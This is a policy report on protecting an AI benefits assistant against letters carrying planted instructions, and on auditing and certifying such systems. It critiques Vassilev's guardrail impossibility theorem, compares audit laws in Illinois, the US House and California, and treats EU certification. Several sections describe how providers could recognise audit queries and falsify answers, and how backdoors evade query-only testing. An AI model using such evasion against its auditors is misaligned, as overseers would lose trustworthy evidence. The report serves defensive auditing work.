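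The office's contract could reasonably require a proof about the classifier, for example that changing any three words leaves the correct label unchanged on a stated share of real letters. As with any robustness score, the contractor should also report accuracy on unaltered letters.

For the assistant, it makes more sense to prove how the ordinary program code around the model behaves. For example, the code could refuse to save any change of bank account until two caseworkers have approved it. A proof that the code always does this would hold no matter what the model wrote or how clever the attack was, but it would not guarantee that the drafts were correct or that the caseworkers read them.

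### Vassilev's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues for a limit that applies to every method, not only the particular methods discussed so far. Apostol Vassilev is a NIST scientist and the first author of the agency's attack taxonomy, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the argument in May 2026. In a NIST statement, Vassilev interprets the proof as meaning that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every possible attack.

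The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It goes as follows:

1. Take a policy and the set of all prompts that it blocks. The set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many computer programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts, it is therefore true that "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
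3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of that statement for some blocked prompt.
4. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof. The program then outputs the prompt in question.
5. This program is short. It consists of some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
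6. The program would therefore output a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

This standard argument is valid as a result about what a checker can prove. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system produce harmful output, but this does not follow from the proof.

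The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, or roughly how far anyone could compress the prompt. A filter can block a message without this information. Every prompt in the proof also comes from the set that the policy blocks by definition, so the proof never produces a prompt that gets through.

Proving Vassilev's conclusion requires showing that the guardrails cannot recognise some harmful prompts as harmful, that they let unrecognised prompts through, and that the model then gives a harmful answer. None of these conditions holds for every system. A system with a single rule that blocks every prompt is useless, but no attack can get past it. A more useful counterexample is a payment-enquiry screen with twenty buttons and no text box, since its makers can check all twenty inputs.

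A theorem of practical interest would therefore have to account for usefulness, for example by stating that no filter can accept every legitimate request and stop every harmful one. Vassilev's discussion of ambiguity supports that claim better than the proof does. A question about how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student or a thief. If all three type the same words, a filter that receives only the text must treat them alike, so it will either refuse the student or help the thief. This argument doesn't depend on Gödel's results, and it shows that designers face a trade-off, but not that an attacker can always get a dangerous answer.

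Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. With finitely many possible prompts, a filter could in principle look up each message in a complete list of the forbidden ones, but Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through every possible prompt. The finite proof has the same gap as the first. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and the theorem holds only because a checker does not verify false statements.

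The practical warning is still sound, because attackers in the public competition described earlier succeeded against all 13 models. A legislature should cite that result, not the theorem, as its reason for not requiring perfect robustness.

### What NIST recommends

In its statement of 9 June 2026, NIST uses the proof to argue against "one and done" security, meaning securing a system once and moving on. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep red teams searching for new attacks, update guardrails against the attacks found, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

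This is good advice even without the theorem. For the benefits office, it means paying for testing both before and after launch, and being able to undo a bad change to a case record quickly. The cost target also has to account for attackers who reuse one wording on many claims.

The theorem contains no estimate of how many attacks succeed or how hard they are to find, so a contractor should not be able to excuse a failure by calling it mathematically inevitable. Vassilev stresses that the theorem provides no method for attacking a system and that defenders can still make their systems harder to break. If a planted letter works on the first try, the contractor should have to explain why its defences were so weak.

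## Setting up independent audits

If a planted letter gets through, the benefits office needs the contractor's test records to judge the contractor's explanation, but the contractor will prefer to show only the flattering ones. In an independent audit, someone who gains nothing from a good result examines the records. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

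### What the auditor examines

An auditor can examine a system, a firm's process or its claims. In a system audit of the benefits assistant, the auditor would check whether it resists planted letters as well as the contract requires. In a process audit, the auditor would check whether the contractor attacks each new version before release, records the failures and fixes them. In a claims audit, the auditor would look for evidence behind a claim in the sales brochure, such as "blocks 99% of hidden instructions".

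The system audit comes closest to what claimants care about, but its findings can go out of date with the next model update. The process audit's findings stay valid longer because good habits carry over from one version to the next. It can also find problems that no product test would reveal, such as one engineer being able to switch off the filters without telling anyone. But a contractor can follow a careful process and still sell a weak product.

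A claims audit is the cheapest type, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on how safe is safe enough. Its flaw is that it rewards firms for promising little, because no auditor could find a firm in breach of a noncommittal statement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) criticizes several leading AI companies for filling their published safety frameworks with phrases like "we may also solicit external expert input".

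*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of the leading developers examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a sound component can give a false impression of the whole. That scope makes sense for a company that trains its own models, but for the benefits assistant, a system audit and a short look at how the contractor releases changes would probably be enough.

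Any auditor of robustness also needs a list of things to check. Owotogbe and colleagues compiled the closest thing to such a list, a set of 44 requirements. Practitioners strongly supported 41 of the 43 that came from the literature. Their support is limited evidence of a requirement's value, because it is easy to agree that an audit should cover something, and they did not have to choose between requirements. The 586 written comments may be more useful, since many concerned practical matters such as the access and evidence an auditor would need. The requirements are still untried, so the benefits office should use them as questions for a prospective auditor.

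### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the frontier laws in California and New York don't require them. New York's legislators originally passed such a requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

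Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings.

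The developer must hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules
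- the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they have
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed

The lead auditor must sign the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. A developer may instead follow a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, but that standard must also require comparably strict independent audits.

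Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but three technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that requiring audits was premature without certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the industry has until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is modest because it mainly checks whether developers follow their own frameworks.

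The reply is partly convincing. An auditor doesn't need to settle any scientific question to check whether a company held the safety review it promised. But the act only lists topics that a framework must cover and sets no required level of safety, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The benefits office would also learn nothing about planted letters from the audit, even if the assistant runs on a covered model.

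### Other audit laws and proposals

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) relies on outside testers more than on auditors. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves. Companies may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator, for instance through a public call, and found none.

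The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. It does not specifically concern AI, but the law firm Cooley treats it as part of the same trend as the Illinois act. Cooley also cites Vietnam's AI law, which requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. Of all these rules, Vietnam's come closest to what a product like the benefits assistant needs.

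The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of audit. A developer that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework, on terms very close to those in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

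The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether protection meets that standard, but it at least requires them to assess safety, not only whether the firm kept its commitments. Firms would have to hire a verifier starting a year after the government licensed the first one able to take a client. This answers the objection that there are no auditors yet, but an official who opposed the scheme could delay it indefinitely by licensing nobody.

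Six representatives from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026). The office of its lead sponsor, Congressman Jay Obernolte, presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. In September OpenAI endorsed "parts of" the bill, its first support for a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

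California's proposed ASSURE Act (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Because the threshold is based on spending, the act would cover a well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue, which the Illinois audit would miss. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

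The California legislature has not yet voted on the bill. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports it in *RTFB*, expects something similar to pass once its drafters have fixed some technical problems. Congress could still block such a law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on AI model development.

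| Scheme | What the outsider judges | Who chooses the outsider | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Compliance with the act and the firm's own framework | The developer | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks of a model | The developer | Voluntary |
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform's compliance with its duties | The platform | In force |
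| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance with the firm's own framework | The developer | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The developer, from licensed verifiers | In committee |
| ASSURE Act | The developer's work, from inside the company | The state | Introduced |

None of the American or European schemes would send an auditor to the benefits assistant's contractor, so the office will have to write an audit into its contract.

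### Who appoints and pays

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, as public companies do with their accountants. This costs taxpayers little, and competing auditors have a reason to keep their prices down. But an auditor may go easy on a developer to keep the contract. Suppose an annual audit costs $500,000 and an auditor usually keeps a client for ten years. The ban on payment by results protects the first year's fee, but a harsh first report puts $4.5 million in later fees at risk. The developer can also look for a lenient auditor before it hires one.

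Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act slightly limits auditors' commercial ties to the platforms they audit. It rules out an auditor that has audited the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, or that sold it related non-audit services in the year before the audit. Illinois has neither rule. Its act bans a "financial interest" but does not define the term, so the ban might not cover an auditor that earns ten times its audit fee by advising the same developer.

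The ASSURE Act would have the state assign auditors, which would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one. An evaluator stationed inside the company, like a government meat inspector in a slaughterhouse, could also notice things that an annual visitor would miss. But the state would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more, and an evaluator who works alongside the engineers for three years may start to see problems their way. A governor could also choose evaluators to punish or favour a company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

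A sensible compromise is for developers to pay into a fund and for a regulator to assign auditors from an approved list. Illinois already charges large developers part of the cost of administering its act, so it has a way to collect the money. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the firms they audit. They also propose standard terms of engagement to stop firms from shopping around.

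The benefits office should choose and pay the assistant's auditor. It has more reason than the contractor to want problems found, but the official who picked the contractor may not welcome a damning report, so a different department should manage the audit. This would be a second-party audit, which is sufficient for enforcing a contract but not for issuing a certificate.

### Competence and independence

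The Illinois act lets developers decide whether an auditor is competent, at least until somebody challenges their choice. For example, an accountancy firm might qualify because it once hired two safety researchers.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out assessments that firms need to comply with state law. The registry will include standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

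The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, which is a fair worry for auditors who work in several states. But Illinois will need its first auditors a year before California's registry has to open, so waiting for international agreement would leave developers to vet auditors in the meantime.

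The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the most detailed rules. A would-be verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that describes its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The government must revoke the licence if the verifier's methods become obsolete. It must also do so if models the verifier has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

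That gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to report too many. A report with 200 recommendations protects the verifier's licence but can make the three that matter hard to find. The government should therefore require verifiers to rank their findings.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would risk bankruptcy for an audit fee. But an injured person could not sue a verifier for carelessness, so the threat of losing their licences would have to keep verifiers careful.

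Many of the people who know how to attack language systems learned to do it at AI companies, so a rule that excluded everyone with industry ties could leave only auditors without that expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, and subcontracting to fill gaps in expertise. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, similar to the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies.

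These are reasonable proposals, though several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger audit market. The benefits office can test competence more directly by giving prospective auditors the weakened copy of the assistant described earlier and seeing which ones break it.

### What the auditor may see

An auditor who can only send queries sees the assistant much as a claimant or landlord would. This kind of access is cheap and puts few secrets at risk, but the auditor can easily miss a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase. Queries also don't show whether the contractor already knew about a weakness.

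Access to a model's internals lets the auditor look for hidden behaviour and design stronger attacks, but it also creates another opportunity for somebody to steal the model. The benefits assistant's contractor may be unable to offer such access because another company owns the model.

Owotogbe and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, code and the firm's own test results. For the benefits assistant, this would probably be more useful than access to the model's internals. An auditor could read the log of attacks that worked in March and ask an engineer why the contractor had not fixed them by June. The contractor can still choose what to show, so the audit clause should list the records the contractor must produce, starting with the complete attack log.

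The Illinois act gives auditors access to "materials". The U.S. House of Representatives bill extends access to staff and systems, and requires the developer to grant it promptly. It also requires that secrecy restrictions on licensed verifiers be narrowly tailored, and that verifiers describe any material limit on access in their reports. Every audit law should copy this reporting rule, because it adds almost no work and gives firms a reason not to refuse access.

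Interviews with staff are harder to arrange than access to documents, because employees may fear for their jobs. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, so it would help if the company and the auditor agreed in writing before the audit on what staff may say without asking permission.

Legislators could also protect staff who speak to auditors. The Illinois act protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, to their own managers or to colleagues with the authority to investigate. It does not list the auditor, even though it creates the audit. Adding "or an auditor appointed under this Act" to the list would fix this.

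### When the firm knows who is asking

An auditor learns little from test queries if the contractor can recognize them. Test letters might stand out because they all arrive on the same morning from claimants with no history. The contractor could then send those letters to a stricter version of the assistant, or have someone correct the drafts by hand.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a similar case from a Reuters investigation. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta found out which search terms they used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements that appeared. The regulators' searches then gave a false impression of compliance, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

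A dishonest firm may need to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues study tests of whether a classifier approves two groups of people at similar rates. To hide an excessive gap, the firm must change at least this many answers:

> (true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

When 400 test cases are split evenly between two groups, a gap one percentage point above the limit equals a difference of two answers in one group (0.01 × 200).

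The auditor can set a trap by including questions to which it already knows the system's real answers, for example because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. Suppose the firm falsifies m of its n answers. If the auditor includes k trap questions, and the firm fails to recognise each one with probability q, the auditor's chance of catching at least one false answer is

> 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

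The benefits office could send the assistant 50 planted letters as ordinary mail and keep the drafts it produces. The auditor would later include the same 50 among its 500 test letters. If attacks succeed on 25 of the 500 and the contractor hides 20 of those to stay within the limit of five, the auditor has an 87% chance of catching it, provided the contractor recognises none of the planted letters. If the contractor recognises half of them, the chance falls to 64%. With only two false answers among 400, as in the fairness test, 50 planted letters would catch the contractor just 22% of the time, even if it recognised none of them.

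The "oblivious audit" that Godinot and colleagues propose makes small lies harder to get away with. It works in three steps:

1. The firm answers a much larger pool of questions than the auditor needs.
2. It sends the auditor a digest of the answers, a kind of fingerprint that would expose any later change.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a secret selection of the questions. An encryption technique called private information retrieval prevents the firm from learning which ones.

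The firm therefore can't identify the two answers that matter. If the pool contains 10,000 cases split evenly between the groups, closing a one-point gap across the pool takes at least 50 false answers. A cautious firm would need more, because the secretly selected cases might still show a gap by chance. Godinot and colleagues prove that the method forces a firm to falsify substantially more answers and makes detection more likely. They also report that it worked in experiments and required little extra computation.

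However, the contractor still knows that an audit is happening, even though the method hides which answers count. It could run the whole pool through a stricter version of the assistant, and the auditor would retrieve a fair sample of answers that don't reflect what users get. The auditor could detect the switch only by comparing the sample with answers obtained as an ordinary user.

The paper develops the method for yes-or-no classifiers, so it would suit the classifier that sorts letters by urgency. The assistant is harder to check because it may write two different drafts for the same letter without any cheating. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless it concerns the payee, the amount or the dates, and recurs when the auditor repeats the test. For most purposes, the office would do better to send the auditor's letters through the ordinary post over several weeks, and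 to make sure the contract allows this.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, one after months inside the company and the other after a week with documents the company chose. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference clear.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for any developer within about a year of the state of the art. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at company-wide risks.

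Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. The trap questions and secret selections described above are small steps in that direction, but they address only false answers and wouldn't reveal that a company had hidden a document or briefed its staff before an interview.

The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. A level 2 audit could find that a developer's safeguards are very poor, but a careless reader might take "level 2" as praise, so buyers should ask for the finding and the level together. The Illinois act does not specify a level of assurance, but it requires auditors to describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, so a careful reader could estimate one.

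Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. The benefits office could adopt this without using the levels. Its auditor might write "we assumed that the test logs were complete" or "we did not see the model supplier's own results", and the office could then decide which assumptions were worrying enough to justify paying for more work.

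### Who reads the report

Cooley, which advises companies on such audits, warns them that a report can show regulators where to look, or become evidence in an investigation or lawsuit. These uses are part of an audit's value to the public, but a company that fears its own audit report may press the auditor to keep criticism vague or to deliver it by telephone. That is a reason to prescribe what the report must contain, as Illinois does.

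Attackers can also learn from a published report. An audit of the benefits assistant might include the exact wording of a letter that still works as an attack. Illinois lets developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, provided they describe and justify the redactions. In a robustness audit, developers could use those grounds to remove most of the important findings.

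In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive only the redacted copy of the report, even when they ask for it. Yet the act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to have one sometimes. Officials should see the full version, because they cannot tell from the redacted copy alone whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a serious weakness.

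Under the U.S. House bill, a licensed verifier would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. Officials could ask for the unredacted report and supporting material, and could challenge excessive redactions in the public version. The main objection is that a government collection of every leading developer's weaknesses would attract spies. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to do.

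For the benefits assistant, the auditor should send the full report to the office and the contractor on the same day. The contractor could have a week to correct factual errors in writing, and the auditor should attach those comments to the report instead of quietly editing it. The public version could state what the auditor examined, how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded, how many weaknesses remained open and what access the contractor refused, without printing any working attack. A claimants' advice centre could use this version. The caseworkers should get a separate page describing what a manipulated draft tends to look like, because they will be the first to see the next one.

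## Issuing, limiting and withdrawing certificates

The benefits office can act on its auditor's full report, but other offices considering the same assistant may want a short statement they can rely on without repeating the audit. A certificate can serve as that statement if buyers know what it covers and when it stops being valid.

### From audit finding to certificate

The owner of a certification scheme decides which products the scheme covers, which standard applies and what rules certifiers must follow. An accreditation body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent. A laboratory tests the product, and the certifier reviews the evidence and decides whether the product meets the standard. After issuing a certificate, the certifier keeps checking the product (called surveillance) and suspends or withdraws the certificate if the product no longer complies.

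The EUCC is the EU's scheme for certifying the security of computing products. For this scheme, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, lists separate documents on accrediting test laboratories, accrediting certifiers and authorising both.

Suppose several benefits offices set up a scheme for claims assistants and adopt the contract clauses on planted letters as their standard. An accredited laboratory would send the letters and count the altered drafts. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the tests would check that the laboratory attacked the right version and reported every result. The certifier would then issue the certificate, repeat some of the tests every month and withdraw the certificate if too many letters altered the drafts.

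Even if everyone does their job, a certificate shows only that the system met the standard. If the standard requires resistance to 50 published letters, an honest certifier has to certify an assistant that resists those 50 and no others.

Applicants can also look for a lenient certifier. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide, a provider applying for approval of its quality management system must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body. This prevents parallel applications, but a firm that one body rejects could still apply to another. Certifiers must report refusals to the national authority that oversees them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, so an attentive authority could notice this.

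### Certifying a product or an organisation

Buyers can easily confuse a certificate for a product with one for the firm that makes it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. If the contractor holds a certificate under this standard, an outside body has found that it has such procedures and follows them. That body may have issued the certificate without testing the assistant on any planted letters.

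In principle, the contractor could hold an ISO 42001 certificate even if 40% of planted letters succeeded, as long as it had recorded the risk and accepted it under its own rules. Advertising an "ISO 42001-certified assistant" would therefore be misleading, because the certificate covers the organisation rather than the assistant.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the related criticism that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people from the risks of AI products. A claimant who loses rent money could be evicted, even though the loss may be only a minor risk to the contractor's reputation.

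A product certificate, like a system audit, is better evidence than a management certificate of how the assistant handles planted letters, but it may not hold for the next version. A management certificate gives some reason to expect that the contractor will test that version too. Neither shows whether the assistant resists attacks that nobody tried, or whether caseworkers read its drafts. If the office can afford only one, it should choose the product certificate and have its auditor check how the contractor releases changes.

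### When the EU requires an outside body

Under the AI Act, the contractor can assess the benefits assistant without an outside assessor. Outside assessors are called notified bodies because governments notify the Commission when they designate them. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, biometric systems are currently the only systems listed in Annex III whose assessment can involve a notified body.

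According to The Art of Service, even providers of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, can choose self-assessment if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A provider needs a notified body if those don't exist or it has applied them only in part. For AI in products such as medical devices, the law on that product determines the procedure. A manufacturer already allowed to assess its own product can keep doing so only if the standards it has applied also cover the AI Act's requirements.

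The EU therefore requires an outside check of some face recognition systems but not of an assistant whose drafts can stop a claimant's payments. One defence of this choice is that qualified assessors are scarce, so sending them every CV screener and benefits system could cause long delays. The amendment lets bodies approved under product laws assess AI for now, and gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

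Self-assessment leaves the contractor to decide whether its own defences are "appropriate". The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new act of parliament, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm. Benefits systems would be a good place to start, because claimants cannot switch to another provider. Until then, the office can get an independent certificate only by requiring one in its contract.

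A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the uses in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The body can renew it after another assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal, but the article doesn't specify whether the certificate remains valid during the appeal. A country or scheme borrowing the text should make suspension immediate so that claimants don't bear the risk in the meantime.

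A certificate can also become doubtful if the notified body that issued it loses its designation. The national authority must assess the effect on the body's certificates and report within three months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The authority must then require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

### What counts as a substantial modification

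A provider must reassess its system after a "substantial modification". The AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

If the office starts letting the assistant decide claims, the assistant's purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions almost certainly doesn't require one. A new version of the underlying model is harder to classify, because only testing can show whether it affects compliance. The contractor might assume that compliance is unaffected, conclude that no new assessment is due, and so never run the tests that would check the assumption.

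For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation don't count as substantial. Contractors may try to stretch this exception by writing that they "will adopt new model versions as they become available", without predicting how those versions will affect security. Regulators should accept a planned change only if the documentation also lists the tests that the new version must pass before anyone uses it.

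If somebody publishes a wording that defeats the assistant, the rule on modifications does not require a new assessment, because the assistant hasn't changed. The provider still has to meet Article 15. A notified body could act on any certificate it had issued, but here the contractor did its own assessment, so there is no certificate to withdraw.

### How cybersecurity rules count towards Article 15

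A provider can use evidence produced under two other EU laws to show that it meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Under the Cybersecurity Act, a certificate from a European scheme can create a presumption of compliance, but only for the requirements it covers.

The other law is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in that act is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the European Union repeated it in a paragraph added to the AI Act in July 2026. According to the recitals, the rule applies only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

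Because of that limit, a declaration about passwords, encryption and software updates should not count as evidence that the benefits assistant resists planted letters. The office should ask to see the part of the declaration that deals with hidden instructions. Neither route covers accuracy or resistance to accidental errors, which Article 15 also requires. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, so a contractor that offers the assistant only as an online service would first have to check whether the law applies.

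Both routes are still new. The first European standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The EU has no cybersecurity certification scheme designed for AI. In *Standardization*, a presentation for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Mitrakas (2024) described a study of how to reuse EUCC certification for AI and where AI would need different evaluation methods.

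### One scheme since 2019

The Cybersecurity Act entered into force on 27 June 2019, and the EUCC followed on 27 February 2024, according to Roschier's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). In January 2026 the EUCC was still the only cybersecurity certification scheme the EU had adopted.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would replace the Cybersecurity Act, includes an evaluation that found the certification framework had "more potential than practical impact". The evaluation attributed delays to procedures, disputes about data sovereignty and difficulties in turning technical drafts into law. *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a position paper from German industry, calls the process "impractical, slow, bureaucratic and costly" and argues that certification should remain voluntary.

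Other schemes have stalled or are still in development. According to Cullen International, EU member states disagreed about whether a cloud certificate should cover only technical security or also strategic risks. ENISA was consulting on a draft scheme for managed security services, such as incident response, until 13 September 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Union Agency for Cybersecurity opened consultation on draft cybersecurity certification scheme*, 2026).

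Under the proposal, ENISA would have 12 months to draft a scheme after the Commission requested one, unless the request set a different period. The Commission would then have 30 days to accept the draft, drop it or return it for up to 90 days of revision. But it could return a draft more than once, and the proposal sets no deadline for turning an accepted draft into law. The 12-month limit would speed up ENISA's work but would not resolve the political disputes that delayed earlier schemes.

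ENISA could also write its own technical specifications, but standards bodies object to this. DIN (2026), the German standards organisation, argues that reforms already under way will give ENISA the standards it needs, so the EU should not create "an additional standard-setting track" inside the agency. DIN wants the law to state clearly that ENISA may write specifications only as a last resort.

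DIN has an interest in keeping this work with the standards bodies, but its worry is reasonable. If CEN-CENELEC and ENISA described different tests for the same attack, the contractor might have to pay for both. The proposal already directs schemes to use existing standards first and ENISA's specifications only where standards are "not available or appropriate". The dispute is therefore mainly about the word "appropriate", which would let officials bypass a finished standard they considered inadequate.

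ENISA should have the power to write specifications covering attacks on language systems, because the European AI standards are so late. Its specifications would also be free to read online once a scheme referred to them, which would help a claimants' advice centre. To limit duplication, each specification could lapse when the Commission accepts a standard on the same subject.

The proposal defines three levels of assurance. At the "basic" level, evaluators review at least the documentation, and a scheme may let providers do the assessment themselves. The "substantial" level covers attacks by people with limited skills and resources, and the "high" level covers attacks by skilled people using state-of-the-art methods. At the two higher levels, evaluators must check that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities.

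This requirement suits ordinary software better than language models. Language models are publicly known to be vulnerable to planted instructions, and there is no complete remedy, so no assistant could get beyond "basic" if the requirement were read literally. The proposal allows substitute checks where the normal ones are inappropriate, and an AI scheme should instead measure how often attacks succeed. The scheme should also test against skilled attacks at both levels, because attackers with small budgets can now be skilled.

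The proposal is not yet law. When ministers debated it on 9 June 2026, member states broadly supported a stronger ENISA but remained divided over excluding high-risk suppliers, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

### Keeping a certificate up to date

If the contractor's supplier released a new model every three months, the assistant could go through 16 versions during a four-year certificate. A scheme can deal with such changes by setting an expiry date, requiring new tests after each change or testing continuously.

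| Method | What it handles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Forces a full review even if nobody reports a problem | Changes and new attacks can go unnoticed until the date |
| Re-testing on change | Catches weaknesses that an update introduces | Misses new attacks on an unchanged system |
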